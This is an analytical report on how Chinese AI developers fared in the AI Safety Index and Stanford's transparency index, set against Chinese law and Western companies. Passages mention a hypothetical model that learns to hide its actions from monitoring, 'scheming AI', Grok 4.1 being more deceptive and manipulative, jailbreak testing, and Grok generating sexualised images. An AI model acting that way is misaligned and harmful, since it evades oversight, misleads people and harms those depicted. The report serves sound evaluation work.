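Z.ai's grade improved most in risk assessment, from an F to a D+. According to the summary given to reviewers for that domain, no national rule dealt with frontier risks. The reviewers instead praised Z.ai for its outside testing. Its grade stayed at a D in current harms, the domain where the labelling rules count.

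DeepSeek's rise is easier to break down because its two passing grades in summer 2025, a D and a D+, account for its whole score of 0.37, so its four Fs must have been close to zero. From that baseline, information sharing added about 0.29 to its overall score, risk assessment 0.17, current harms 0.11 and safety frameworks 0.09, while governance lowered it slightly. The law on incident reporting may have contributed to the gain in information sharing, and the labelling law to the gain in current harms, but neither can explain the gain in risk assessment.

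If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, moving from an F to an A on both labelling and incident reporting would have added about 0.16 to a company's overall score. This generous estimate accounts for a third of Z.ai's rise and a quarter of DeepSeek's. The summary may also have made reviewers more lenient in general, but nobody outside the panel can measure that effect.

That edition's changes to the panel and the indicators may also have helped. The institute dropped two tests of resistance to attack. In the previous edition, it had told DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability". Two of the new indicators counted signatures on the Seoul commitments and the superintelligence statement, and Z.ai had both. The institute also moved the indicator on lobbying from governance to information sharing and renamed it "policy engagement". Reviewers praised DeepSeek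 and Alibaba Cloud there for helping to write national standards.

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute could contrast China, which regulated AI, with the United States, which did not. In 2026 the institute kept the legal summary and added extracts from laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal directly with catastrophic risks from AI. By then, some American states had stricter rules than China on the most severe risks.

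### Five kinds of rules

The 2026 summary sorts Chinese rules into five tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Legal force | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Data Security Law, 2023 measures on generative AI, 2025 labelling measures | Binding | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension, loss of licence, prosecution |
| Local law | AI regulations in Shanghai and Shenzhen | Binding, but mostly written to promote the industry | Loss of subsidies, tax breaks or computing vouchers |
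| Voluntary standards | Basic security requirements for generative AI | Recommended | No direct penalty, but regulators use some of them to judge compliance with binding rules |
| Drafts | Shanghai's draft standard for testing multimodal models | None yet | None yet |
| Policy guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, leaders' speeches | None | Less state support and goodwill |

"Voluntary" is a slightly misleading word for the third tier. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to assess the security of their services, and a voluntary standard supplies the method. A company can legally ignore the standard, but it may then fail the required assessment. This is probably Chinese regulators' strongest means of control over a model before its release, although the standard does not mention frontier risks.

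Local law matters less for these three companies. Shenzhen requires an advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but Z.ai registered its GLM models in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba registered theirs in Zhejiang province.

The institute admits that it does not know whether a company is more likely to keep its own promises, like those American companies make, or to follow a Chinese draft that is not yet in force. It left that judgment to the reviewers, so two of them could reasonably give very different amounts of credit for the same draft.

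### Labels and incident reports

Chinese law earned the clearest credit for labelling. Under a binding standard in force since September 2025, AI companies must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public. Each file must also carry hidden metadata that marks it as AI-generated and identifies the provider, the distributor and the content. A hidden watermark, which would be harder to remove than metadata, is optional.

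The grading sheet gives the three Chinese companies a single shared "Yes" for watermarking. The evidence is the labelling law itself and a note that the government acts against companies that break it. Nobody seems to have checked whether pictures and text from Qwen or GLM carry the labels. The sheet grades OpenAI more strictly, classing its removable image metadata as "No watermarking", although the Chinese standard relies on metadata too. The Chinese companies' visible labels are a real advantage, but whoever runs the service has to add them. Someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on their own computer can produce text without any label.

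Incident reporting is a weaker case. Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires providers to remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. The institute notes that the reporting duty is not directly tied to catastrophic events.

Suppose a model in everyday use inside its developer's company learns to hide its actions from monitoring. If this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, California's SB 53 would require the developer to report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life were in imminent danger. Article 14 would probably not apply, because the model has produced no unlawful content. Reviewers can fairly give a Chinese company credit for incident reporting if they take into account which incidents Chinese law covers.

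Reviewers may also have missed a rule that deserved credit. The general introduction to Chinese law lists 2026 measures on human-like AI chat services, but the sheet for current harms covers only privacy and labelling, even though self-harm and suicides linked to chatbots weighed heavily in that domain.

By 2026 the institute's key findings no longer included praise for legally required practices. Instead, the institute told each of the three companies that "its rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". "Largely" is hard to reconcile with the scoring method, because with equal weights, top marks for labelling and incident reporting would be worth about 0.14 of Z.ai's 0.88 points.

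The remark is also one-sided. Western companies were updating their safety frameworks under legal deadlines too, but the institute did not tell any of them that their ratings reflected regulation. Whether a legal duty should count depends on what readers want from the index. A label required by law protects the public as well as a voluntary one, but it doesn't reveal much about the company.

### Frontier risks in drafts and guidance

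The most explicit Chinese text on severe risks is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by the national committee for information-security standards. It lists loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, and says that loss of control over AI itself poses risks to "the survival and development of humanity". It recommends regular safety testing, with goals and scope defined in advance, and a shared database of AI vulnerabilities.

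Shanghai's draft standard goes into more detail about testing. One article lists dangerous abilities a model might have, including writing malicious software, helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, deceiving people, and copying or improving itself. But a later article requires tests only for hacking, such as phishing emails, password cracking and exploiting security holes. A company could therefore comply with that article without testing for biological weapons. It is unclear whether the draft will apply outside Shanghai.

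The institute gave reviewers conflicting summaries of China's national standards. Reviewers of risk assessment read that no national standard, "whether mandatory or recommended", explicitly addressed frontier risks. Reviewers of safety frameworks read about a recommended national standard on AI risk management that lists chemical and biological weapons and loss of control among its risks. The second summary seems to be right, since it cites the relevant appendix. The standard is voluntary, so the discrepancy doesn't change what companies must do, but reviewers who saw only the first summary had an incomplete picture.

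### What the existential-safety domain measures

The first of the domain's four indicators is the company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute found no public strategy from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, though Z.ai says it has an internal one. It found research plans and partial commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no explicit strategy. None of the nine companies had published a numerical estimate of how likely its control measures were to fail.

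The second indicator covers how a company monitors the models its own staff use. None of the three Chinese companies has published a plan for this monitoring. In winter 2025, reviewers said the monitoring Z.ai described in the survey was relatively concrete but inadequate for "powerful scheming AI".

For the third, the institute counts publications since 2023 that could help prevent large-scale harm from AI:

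| Company | Publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral | 0 each |

Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside researcher, built the original list, and the institute's staff added the Chinese companies. The staff may have missed some papers, but a few more would not close a gap this large.

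The last indicator is support for outside safety researchers. Google DeepMind distributes $5 million to $15 million a year through a fund it runs, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute found no grants or mentoring programmes at the Chinese companies. It did count their open weights as deep access for researchers, arguably more than Anthropic offers most researchers. Two reviewers objected in winter 2025 that releasing the weights of frontier models might do more harm than good.

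Leaders' statements about extreme risks count towards information sharing, so Z.ai did not directly benefit here from its chief executive signing the superintelligence statement.

In winter 2025, Z.ai scored 0.33 in this domain, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.00, meaning every reviewer who graded them gave them an F. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade in 2026, a D+. Matching that grade would raise Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to about 1.1 overall, a D. DeepSeek would reach 0.69 and still narrowly fail.

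### Is deference the same as passivity?

In 2026, the institute advised going beyond deference to regulators. It faulted all three companies, writing that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

There is little evidence that the companies are deferring to the government. For DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the grading sheet records only that staff found no public strategy, which could mean deference to Beijing, lack of interest or an unpublished plan. Z.ai reported an internal plan and several safeguards, so "complete" is too strong if its answers are true. In winter 2025, the institute praised Z.ai for being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. The two judgments are compatible, because letting the authorities intervene in an emergency is sensible but does little to prevent one.

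The best reply to the charge is in the institute's own introduction to Chinese law, which suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they work under different regulatory expectations. A company has little reason to promise what the state already requires. It may also be wary of announcing its own rules on a subject where officials are still deciding theirs.

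American experience gives this reply some support. Voluntary promises have been easy to withdraw, and a binding state rule would be harder to drop. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models outpaced its safety measures, but in 2026 it replaced this commitment with weaker conditions that depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind first said in its framework that it "would" put development on hold, then that its response "may" include doing so, and then made no such commitment.

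However, Chinese regulation can explain a missing company commitment only where a relevant rule exists. It is a good explanation for why Alibaba has not publicly pledged to label AI-generated images, but not for the lack of a plan for controlling very capable AI, because the first four tiers of Chinese rules contain nothing that the institute considered relevant to existential safety. That leaves only non-binding guidance, some of which has little to do with controlling AI. One of the three items listed is a remark by Xi Jinping about building an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. He was talking about chips and basic software, so "controllable" most likely means that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. Premier Li Qiang's statement that humans must control AI is more relevant, but it includes no guidance on how developers should do this.

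Nor are the three companies strangers to voluntary pledges, as their signatures on the Chinese industry's safety commitments show.

Following the government's lead would take considerable work, because the Governance Framework 2.0 calls on developers to test their models regularly for signs that people could lose control of them. Nearly nine months after the framework came out, the institute had found no published results of such tests from any of the three companies. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security holes in real software, but it presented the score as an achievement and drew no conclusions about risk.

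The reviewers make a strong case that the Chinese companies have shown little preparation. Their case that deference to the government is the reason is weak, because Meta, xAI and Mistral also got an F in this domain and don't answer to the Chinese government. The Chinese companies may be testing for loss of control and reporting the results privately to regulators. If so, a regulator could confirm this without publishing the results, and reviewers would then have grounds to treat deference as a safety practice.

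## DeepSeek and Alibaba in Stanford's transparency index

DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba scored 26 in the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, where the average was about 41. Both companies had published their models' weights and long technical papers, but neither scored any points on the 19 indicators covering the models' use, their effects, and how the company monitors them after release. The index did not include Z.ai.

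### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores one flagship model per company on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point or nothing, and the total is the company's score. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into building the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

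The index gives no partial credit, so the details of each indicator matter. For example, Alibaba got the point for data size because it said it had trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. It also listed the 119 languages and dialects in the data, but got no point for language composition because that indicator requires developers to disclose the share of each language that makes up at least 1% of the text.

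Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes a report on each company with the evidence and reason for every score, so outsiders can check the scoring. This is an advantage over the AI Safety Index, which keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, were second and third. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40. DeepSeek was eighth of the 13 companies, followed by Meta with 31 and Alibaba with 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with scores of 14.

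The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50, compared with about 35 for the eight with closed ones, but that lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) later published the paper in a journal, apparently without new scores. The existing scores are for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, both from the first half of 2025. Both companies have since replaced these models.

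### What the two companies disclosed

The table groups the scores from Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*.

| Subject | Indicators | DeepSeek (R1) | Alibaba (Qwen 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building the model** | **34** | **11** | **6** |
| Where the data came from | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Filtering and processing of data | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Size, content and accessibility of data | 5 | 1 | 1 |
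| Computing power and its environmental cost | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Training methods and code | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total cost and organisation of staff | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **The model and its release** | **30** | **14** | **12** |
| Architecture and other basic facts | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Risks | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Safeguards added in training | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Release | 8 | 5 | 5 |
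| **Use and effects** | **36** | **7** | **8** |
| Usage data | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rules, protection against attacks, usage policies and accountability | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **32** | **26** |

DeepSeek's lead over Alibaba comes mostly from the first domain, and above all from its disclosures about computing power. It reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips to train V3, the model underlying R1, and 512 to turn V3 into R1. Stanford's team could work out from DeepSeek's papers that the whole process took about 67 days and 2.8 million chip-hours. Alibaba disclosed neither its hardware nor its training time.

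DeepSeek narrowly missed two points. It didn't state the total number of calculations used in training, although outsiders can estimate this from the chip-hours. It put training costs at about $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, but these figures cover only computing, while the indicator requires the cost of the whole model, including staff and data.

Alibaba did slightly better in the third domain. It earned three points because its terms for the Qwen chatbot bar under-18s, list forbidden uses and mention automated checks for violations. It earned two more because its cloud service offers content filters and extra data protection for business customers.

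Some of the marking was generous. To get the point for a product roadmap, a company is supposed to give approximate dates or version milestones, but DeepSeek got it for telling users to look forward to "multimodal support and other cutting-edge features", with no date. Alibaba got the point for naming its computing provider because a page states that Alibaba Cloud developed Qwen. Alibaba probably trained Qwen on its own cloud, but the quoted sentence doesn't establish that. Each report contains a few judgment calls like these, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

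### What open weights leave out

DeepSeek and Alibaba each got three of the four points for basic facts about the model, while Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney got none. Publishing weights makes this kind of disclosure almost unavoidable. To run Qwen 3, a user needs the configuration file that describes its architecture, so Alibaba has to supply the file and earns a point for it.

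Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3 on "plain web pages and e-books". DeepSeek did not say whether it had collected the e-books itself or taken them from an existing dataset, and it named none of its main sources. The European Open Source AI Index, a separate project that rates how open AI models are, likewise found R1's weights available but its training data undocumented. There is no reliable way to reconstruct a list of sources from the weights.

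Risk testing is different because outsiders can test a downloaded model themselves. They have often done so with DeepSeek's models, but the index awards points for results that the developer publishes when it releases the model. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reported results on 18 benchmarks for mathematics, coding, general knowledge and similar abilities, but Stanford's team found no measurements of risk. A table of how often HarmBench attacks succeed against R1, by type of harm, would have earned the point.

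DeepSeek got a point for listing the risks it considers. The list, in its guide to how its models work, covers made-up answers, privacy, copyright, data security, harmful content, bias and discrimination, but not biological weapons or loss of control. A company can earn this point even if its list leaves out the most serious risks. Alibaba published no such list for Qwen 3 and got none of the ten points for risks and safeguards.

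Alibaba has announced more than 300 million downloads of Qwen models, over 90,000 business deployments and 200 million users of its Quark app in China. None of these figures earned a point for usage, because the indicators require specific ones, such as the number of queries per month through each main channel or the monthly users of each of the five biggest products. DeepSeek and Alibaba could both report traffic on the chatbots and paid services they run, although they can't count the queries that people run on downloaded copies of their models.

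Open weights didn't help with monitoring after release either. By the time of Stanford's check, DeepSeek's website had a "report a vulnerability" button, an improvement from when Wiz discovered the exposed database and found no security contact. However, DeepSeek didn't say how quickly it would respond or whether it would publish what it found, so it got no credit for incident reporting. Its terms of use also forbid probing its systems for weaknesses without permission, and Alibaba has a similar ban for the Qwen chatbot. Neither company promises to leave well-meaning researchers alone. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the weights on their own computers, but those tests don't cover the filters on the official service.

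Most of these gaps are common across the industry. As a group, the 13 companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, usage and impact, and none adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Alibaba had published this overlap for Qwen 2 but stopped with Qwen 3.

### Who wrote the reports

Stanford's team asked companies to write their own transparency reports, but only 30% of those it contacted agreed, down from 74% in 2024. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta each submitted one. The team compiled the reports on DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI from public information. It also used an AI agent to look for information it might have missed, and checked what the agent found.

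A company that writes its own report can disclose something new just to earn a point. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies on the same 100 indicators as in 2023 but asked them for reports instead of relying on what they had already published. Wan and colleagues write that companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and that the average score rose from 37 to 58. Some of the new disclosures took very little effort. For instance, several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data.

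If DeepSeek and Alibaba had each gained 16.6 points by writing a report in 2025, they would have scored about 49 and 43, both above the average. These estimates are probably too high, because the team made several indicators stricter in 2025 and the companies that volunteered in 2024 were presumably more willing to disclose information. But DeepSeek could easily have gained at least one point by converting its chip-hours into the total number of calculations.

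The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged over 50, about twice the average of the other six. Most of that gap is due to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which may care more about transparency. The other four self-reporting companies averaged in the thirties, not far above DeepSeek's 32. Anthropic, whose report Stanford's team compiled, scored higher than all four.

Score changes since 2024 are just as mixed. Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports, but Anthropic lost only 5 points while Mistral lost 37. Meta lost 29 despite submitting a report in both years. Writing a report probably helps, but a company that has already published a lot can do well without one, and not writing one explains only part of the Chinese companies' low scores.

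The team looked at some Chinese-language sources. In a report on state broadcaster CCTV's website, it found that Alibaba appeared to have signed a data-licensing deal with China Media Group. Alibaba still got no point for licensed data because it hadn't identified its main sources itself. Language therefore seems to explain the two companies' missing points less well than their choice not to take part.

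### How the ranking compares with the AI Safety Index

Among the eight companies that both indices now cover, Anthropic ranks first in each, and Google and OpenAI are also in the top three. Mistral and xAI are near the bottom of both.

The two indices appear to differ most on DeepSeek and Meta. DeepSeek is one point ahead of Meta in the transparency index but far behind it in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Much of this difference is due to timing. The companies were almost level in both indices when Stanford's scores came out, since Meta led by only 0.08 in the winter 2025 AI Safety Index, published the same month. The gap widened over the following months, and Stanford's team has not rescored either company. DeepSeek's lead in the transparency index is also partly due to a fall in Meta's score, which had halved from 60 the year before.

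The two indices also count different things. DeepSeek got 23 of its 32 points for describing how it built R1 and for disclosures about the model's basic properties, access, capabilities and release. Hardly any of this would raise its grade in the AI Safety Index.

Roughly a quarter of the transparency indicators resemble ones in the AI Safety Index. These include indicators on risk tests, safeguards, thresholds, bug bounties, incident reports and whistleblowing. Alibaba scored one point in total on this group, which fits its D- in the AI Safety Index.

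Alibaba earned that one point, for commitments to governments, by signing the Chinese industry's AI Safety Commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave the same signature little weight. The institute credited all three Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content because the law requires labels, but Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba no credit because it was unclear whether the detection tools Alibaba describes work on Qwen 3's output.

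The biggest difference is in how the two indices treat an admission. On many of Stanford's indicators, a company earns the point if it says openly that it does not do something. Alibaba missed at least ten safety-related indicators where this would have worked:

- outside testing before release
- contracts with risk evaluators
- risk thresholds
- protection of weights against theft
- a bug bounty
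- a process for outsiders to report flaws
- legal protection for researchers
- evaluation with government bodies
- an oversight body
- a whistleblowing policy

If Alibaba has none of these, it could have raised its score from 26 to 36 by saying so, and overtaken both DeepSeek and Meta without making Qwen any safer. Rewarding such disclosure is reasonable for a transparency index, because customers and regulators are better off knowing that a safeguard is missing than guessing, but it makes a high score weak evidence of good safety practice. Z.ai admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing and still received an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, whereas the same admission would have earned it a point in Stanford's index.

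## Chinese developers compared with Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta, xAI and Mistral averaged 0.77 in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek averaged 0.74. Nationality therefore barely predicts the score among the six lowest-graded companies.

| Domain | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
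| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall score** | **1.32** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.65** | **0.47** | **0.33** |

All six failed existential safety. The winter 2025 edition had a similar pattern. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) grouped Meta and xAI with DeepSeek among the companies with the worst grades in that domain.

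### Nationality and three other explanations

The three companies that scored above 2.0 are all American. They also all keep the weights of their strongest models private, have a published safety framework, and answered the survey. Because these features always occur together at the top of the table, the leaders' grades can't show which of them matters. Among the bottom six they come apart:

| Company | Score | Based in | Weights of strongest model | Safety framework | Answered survey |
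|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | US | Private | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | China | Public | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | China | Private | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | US | Private | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | China | Public | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | France | Public | No | No |

The two companies that answered the survey averaged 1.10, against 0.58 for the four that didn't. Companies that keep their weights private averaged 0.95, against 0.56 for those that release them, and companies with a framework averaged 0.99, against 0.64 for those without one. All three differences are much larger than the 0.03-point difference between the Western and Chinese companies.

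Six companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Meta raises the average of whichever group it is in. Without Meta, the advantage of having a framework shrinks to 0.01, and the Chinese companies average 0.74 against 0.49 for the Western ones. The survey answers themselves probably added less than 0.1 to Z.ai's score, which is too little to explain the gap between companies that replied and those that didn't. It is more likely that companies with safety work to report are readier to reply.

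The Western and Chinese averages are close partly because the Western one includes only the West's lowest scorers. All six Western companies averaged 1.54, about twice the Chinese average. The scores were also not close in the Future of Life Institute's earlier summer 2025 edition, where xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06, both far ahead of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

### Meta's lead over Z.ai

Based on the point values of the letter grades, Meta leads Z.ai by 1.3 in both risk assessment and governance, 1.0 in safety frameworks and 0.3 in information sharing, but trails by 1.0 in current harms. Its average lead across the six domains is 0.48, close to the published 0.44.

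#### Risk assessment and the new framework

Meta published a new safety framework in April 2026. In it, Meta added loss of control to the risks it tests for and committed to publishing a report on its tests with each major release. The first flagship model the framework covered was Muse Spark, whose weights Meta has kept private after years of releasing its Llama models openly.

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual refusals and rated its chemical and biological weapons risk as "high", because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower". Outside testers included Apollo Research, which looked for deception, and Irregular, which tested hacking. They finished before Meta's staff began using the model widely, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished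 only after broad internal use had begun.

Meta deserves its lead in this domain, since Z.ai commissioned no outside testing for its flagship. Meta's D+ even looks a little harsh, because the grading scale describes a D as having no external review. But Meta reported no tests for manipulation, and it doesn't disclose which test results separate "high" from "moderate" biological risk. Outsiders therefore can't check Meta's judgment in clearing Muse Spark for release.

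Meta may have received some credit it didn't deserve. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta's bug bounties for covering catastrophic risks, but the grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security flaws, such as those that allow training data to be extracted.

Meta's score rose by 0.22, but the company would have moved from sixth place to fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that.

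#### Governance

Meta, unlike Z.ai, described its whistleblowing policy in the survey. Reviewers thought the policy reasonable on paper but marked Meta down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Such an agreement bars people who sign it from criticising the company and, without an exception for safety, can silence the people a whistleblowing policy is meant to protect.

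Z.ai has no reported cases of this kind but got an F, against Meta's D+. Reviewers evidently preferred Meta's decent policy and bad record to Z.ai's lack of any visible policy or record. That is defensible, because Meta's staff can at least cite the policy to the company. But it makes Meta's lead in governance weak evidence that its employees can speak more freely than Z.ai's.

#### Child safety

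Meta trails Z.ai only in the current harms domain. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

The verdict is about Meta's platforms in general, so it is weak evidence about Muse Spark. Meta had asked the judge to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. An allegation in the same state's court filings is closer to the subject of the index. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved giving minors access to chatbot companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite warnings from Meta's own staff. Meta says the state's attorney general picked documents selectively.

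Without benchmark scores for Muse Spark, Meta had no good results to offset this record, while Z.ai had mixed results and a much milder incident. The two companies' scores, which differ by 1.0 point, are therefore based on largely different evidence.

### xAI's fall

xAI was fourth in winter 2025 and seventh in summer 2026. In between, its chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users. Eleven days later it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from undressing people in photos, but investigators found that the standalone Grok app could still do it.

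The scandal can't explain the whole fall. xAI's score dropped by at least 0.47, or at least 2.8 points in total across the six domains. To lose all of those points in current harms, xAI would have needed a B- there in winter, when even Anthropic got a C+. Part of the drop came from governance, where xAI's grade fell from a D to an F. xAI also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the index began.

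Z.ai's lead over xAI depends on current harms, the only domain where Z.ai has the higher letter grade. Without that domain, Z.ai would average about 0.7 and xAI between 0.63 and 0.79, so either could be ahead. xAI has higher letter grades in risk assessment and safety frameworks because it has published some tests and a weak framework.

xAI's tests cover biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, but not whether Grok could speed up AI research. xAI also did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level. Its own results showed that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but xAI released it anyway. The company's framework allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh a bad test result.

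xAI's D- for this work is still above Z.ai's F. Giving some credit for unflattering results makes sense, because a company would otherwise do better to publish nothing. But the credit is for informing the public, and Grok's users were no safer for it.

### Mistral and DeepSeek

Mistral and DeepSeek are the closest match in the index. Both released the weights of their strongest models, neither had a safety framework, and neither answered the survey. They got the same letter grade in five of the six domains. In the sixth, current harms, DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral an F, which accounts for 0.12 of the 0.14-point gap between them.

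Mistral Large 3 had the worst average on all four safety benchmarks. Hackers had also stolen 450 repositories containing source code and training data from Mistral. Like the cyberattack on DeepSeek, the theft is weak evidence that the model is harmful.

Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models has some merit in other domains, but not in current harms. Mistral told Axios that businesses using open weights can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. But Z.ai also publishes its weights, and it got a C- in current harms. The benchmarks test a model as its developer released it, so Mistral's would have scored just as badly with private weights.

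#### What the comparison shows about nationality

Mistral, a French company, received the same low grades as DeepSeek from reviewers who saw no framework, published tests or whistleblowing policy from either company. If the reviewers were biased against Chinese companies, the bias was not strong enough to put DeepSeek below Mistral.

A single pair can't rule out a smaller bias. Mistral's leaders dismiss the risks of advanced AI more than the leaders of any other company in the index, and Mistral may have lost points for this that DeepSeek lost for some other reason. The background notes on Chinese law may also have helped DeepSeek, hiding a bias against it. The institute could test for bias by having a second panel grade the same evidence without company names, although the references to Chinese law would be hard to disguise.

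Nationality could also affect the grades by influencing what companies publish. California requires large developers to publish a framework, which gives an American company a reason to write one. China has no such requirement, so DeepSeek lacks that reason. The grades would then reflect a real difference between countries, even with fair marking.

Mistral's F is a poor test of whether European law makes companies safer, because it reflects what the company had done before EU compliance deadlines. The Future of Life Institute contrasts Europe's leading role in regulation with Mistral's last place, but it also notes that those deadlines were still approaching. A later edition of the index will be a fairer test.

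### Incidents at the leading companies

The leading American companies have been linked to far worse incidents than Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly seen signs of imminent violence in the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI only banned the account, eight months before the attack, and the suspect opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised and promised closer contact with the police.

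Google faced several lawsuits over teenagers who harmed or killed themselves after using Character.AI, a separate company that Google had supported. Those cases settled in 2026. Another family is suing over Google's own chatbot, Gemini. Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few.

For current harms, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Z.ai got a C-. Z.ai's listed incident was collecting too much user data, and it should have finished ahead of the other three if reviewers had gone by incidents alone. Benchmark results must be much of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic finished ahead of Z.ai, though Google's results were no better than Z.ai's overall.

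A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more tragedies than a less popular one, even if the two are equally safe per conversation. The index doesn't adjust for this, which helps smaller companies, including some of the Chinese ones.

### Weakened pause pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's current policy promises a delay only under certain conditions. One is that Anthropic still has "a significant lead" over competitors, so the promise no longer applies if a rival catches up.

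OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' models already pose. If it does so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than theirs.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, even though one reviewer wrote in the same edition that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel evidently gave more weight to the rest of Anthropic's framework, with its detailed thresholds and outside reviews, than to the promise Anthropic had dropped.

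Reviewers could identify Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause only because the company had published both versions of its framework. A company that never made that promise can't be faulted for breaking it. Published frameworks are also acquiring legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and to explain material changes within 30 days. From 2028, an Illinois law will require outside auditors to check compliance every year.

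The counterargument is that these laws enforce only a company's latest framework, so a developer can remove an inconvenient promise, explain why, and fully comply with what is left. Enforcement may even encourage companies to promise less. A pause is also the most burdensome commitment in a framework and the one that matters most if the other safeguards fail, so removing it arguably deserved a lower grade even if the rest of the document improved.

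In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of an industry-wide pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a rule for when it would stop, and the American proposals don't define what would trigger a pause.

The Chinese companies would still trail the four leaders if the panel had given those leaders zero points for safety frameworks, so generous credit for weakened frameworks does not explain the gap. Meta would have scored about 1.0, ahead of Z.ai's 0.88, and the order of the top four would have stayed the same.
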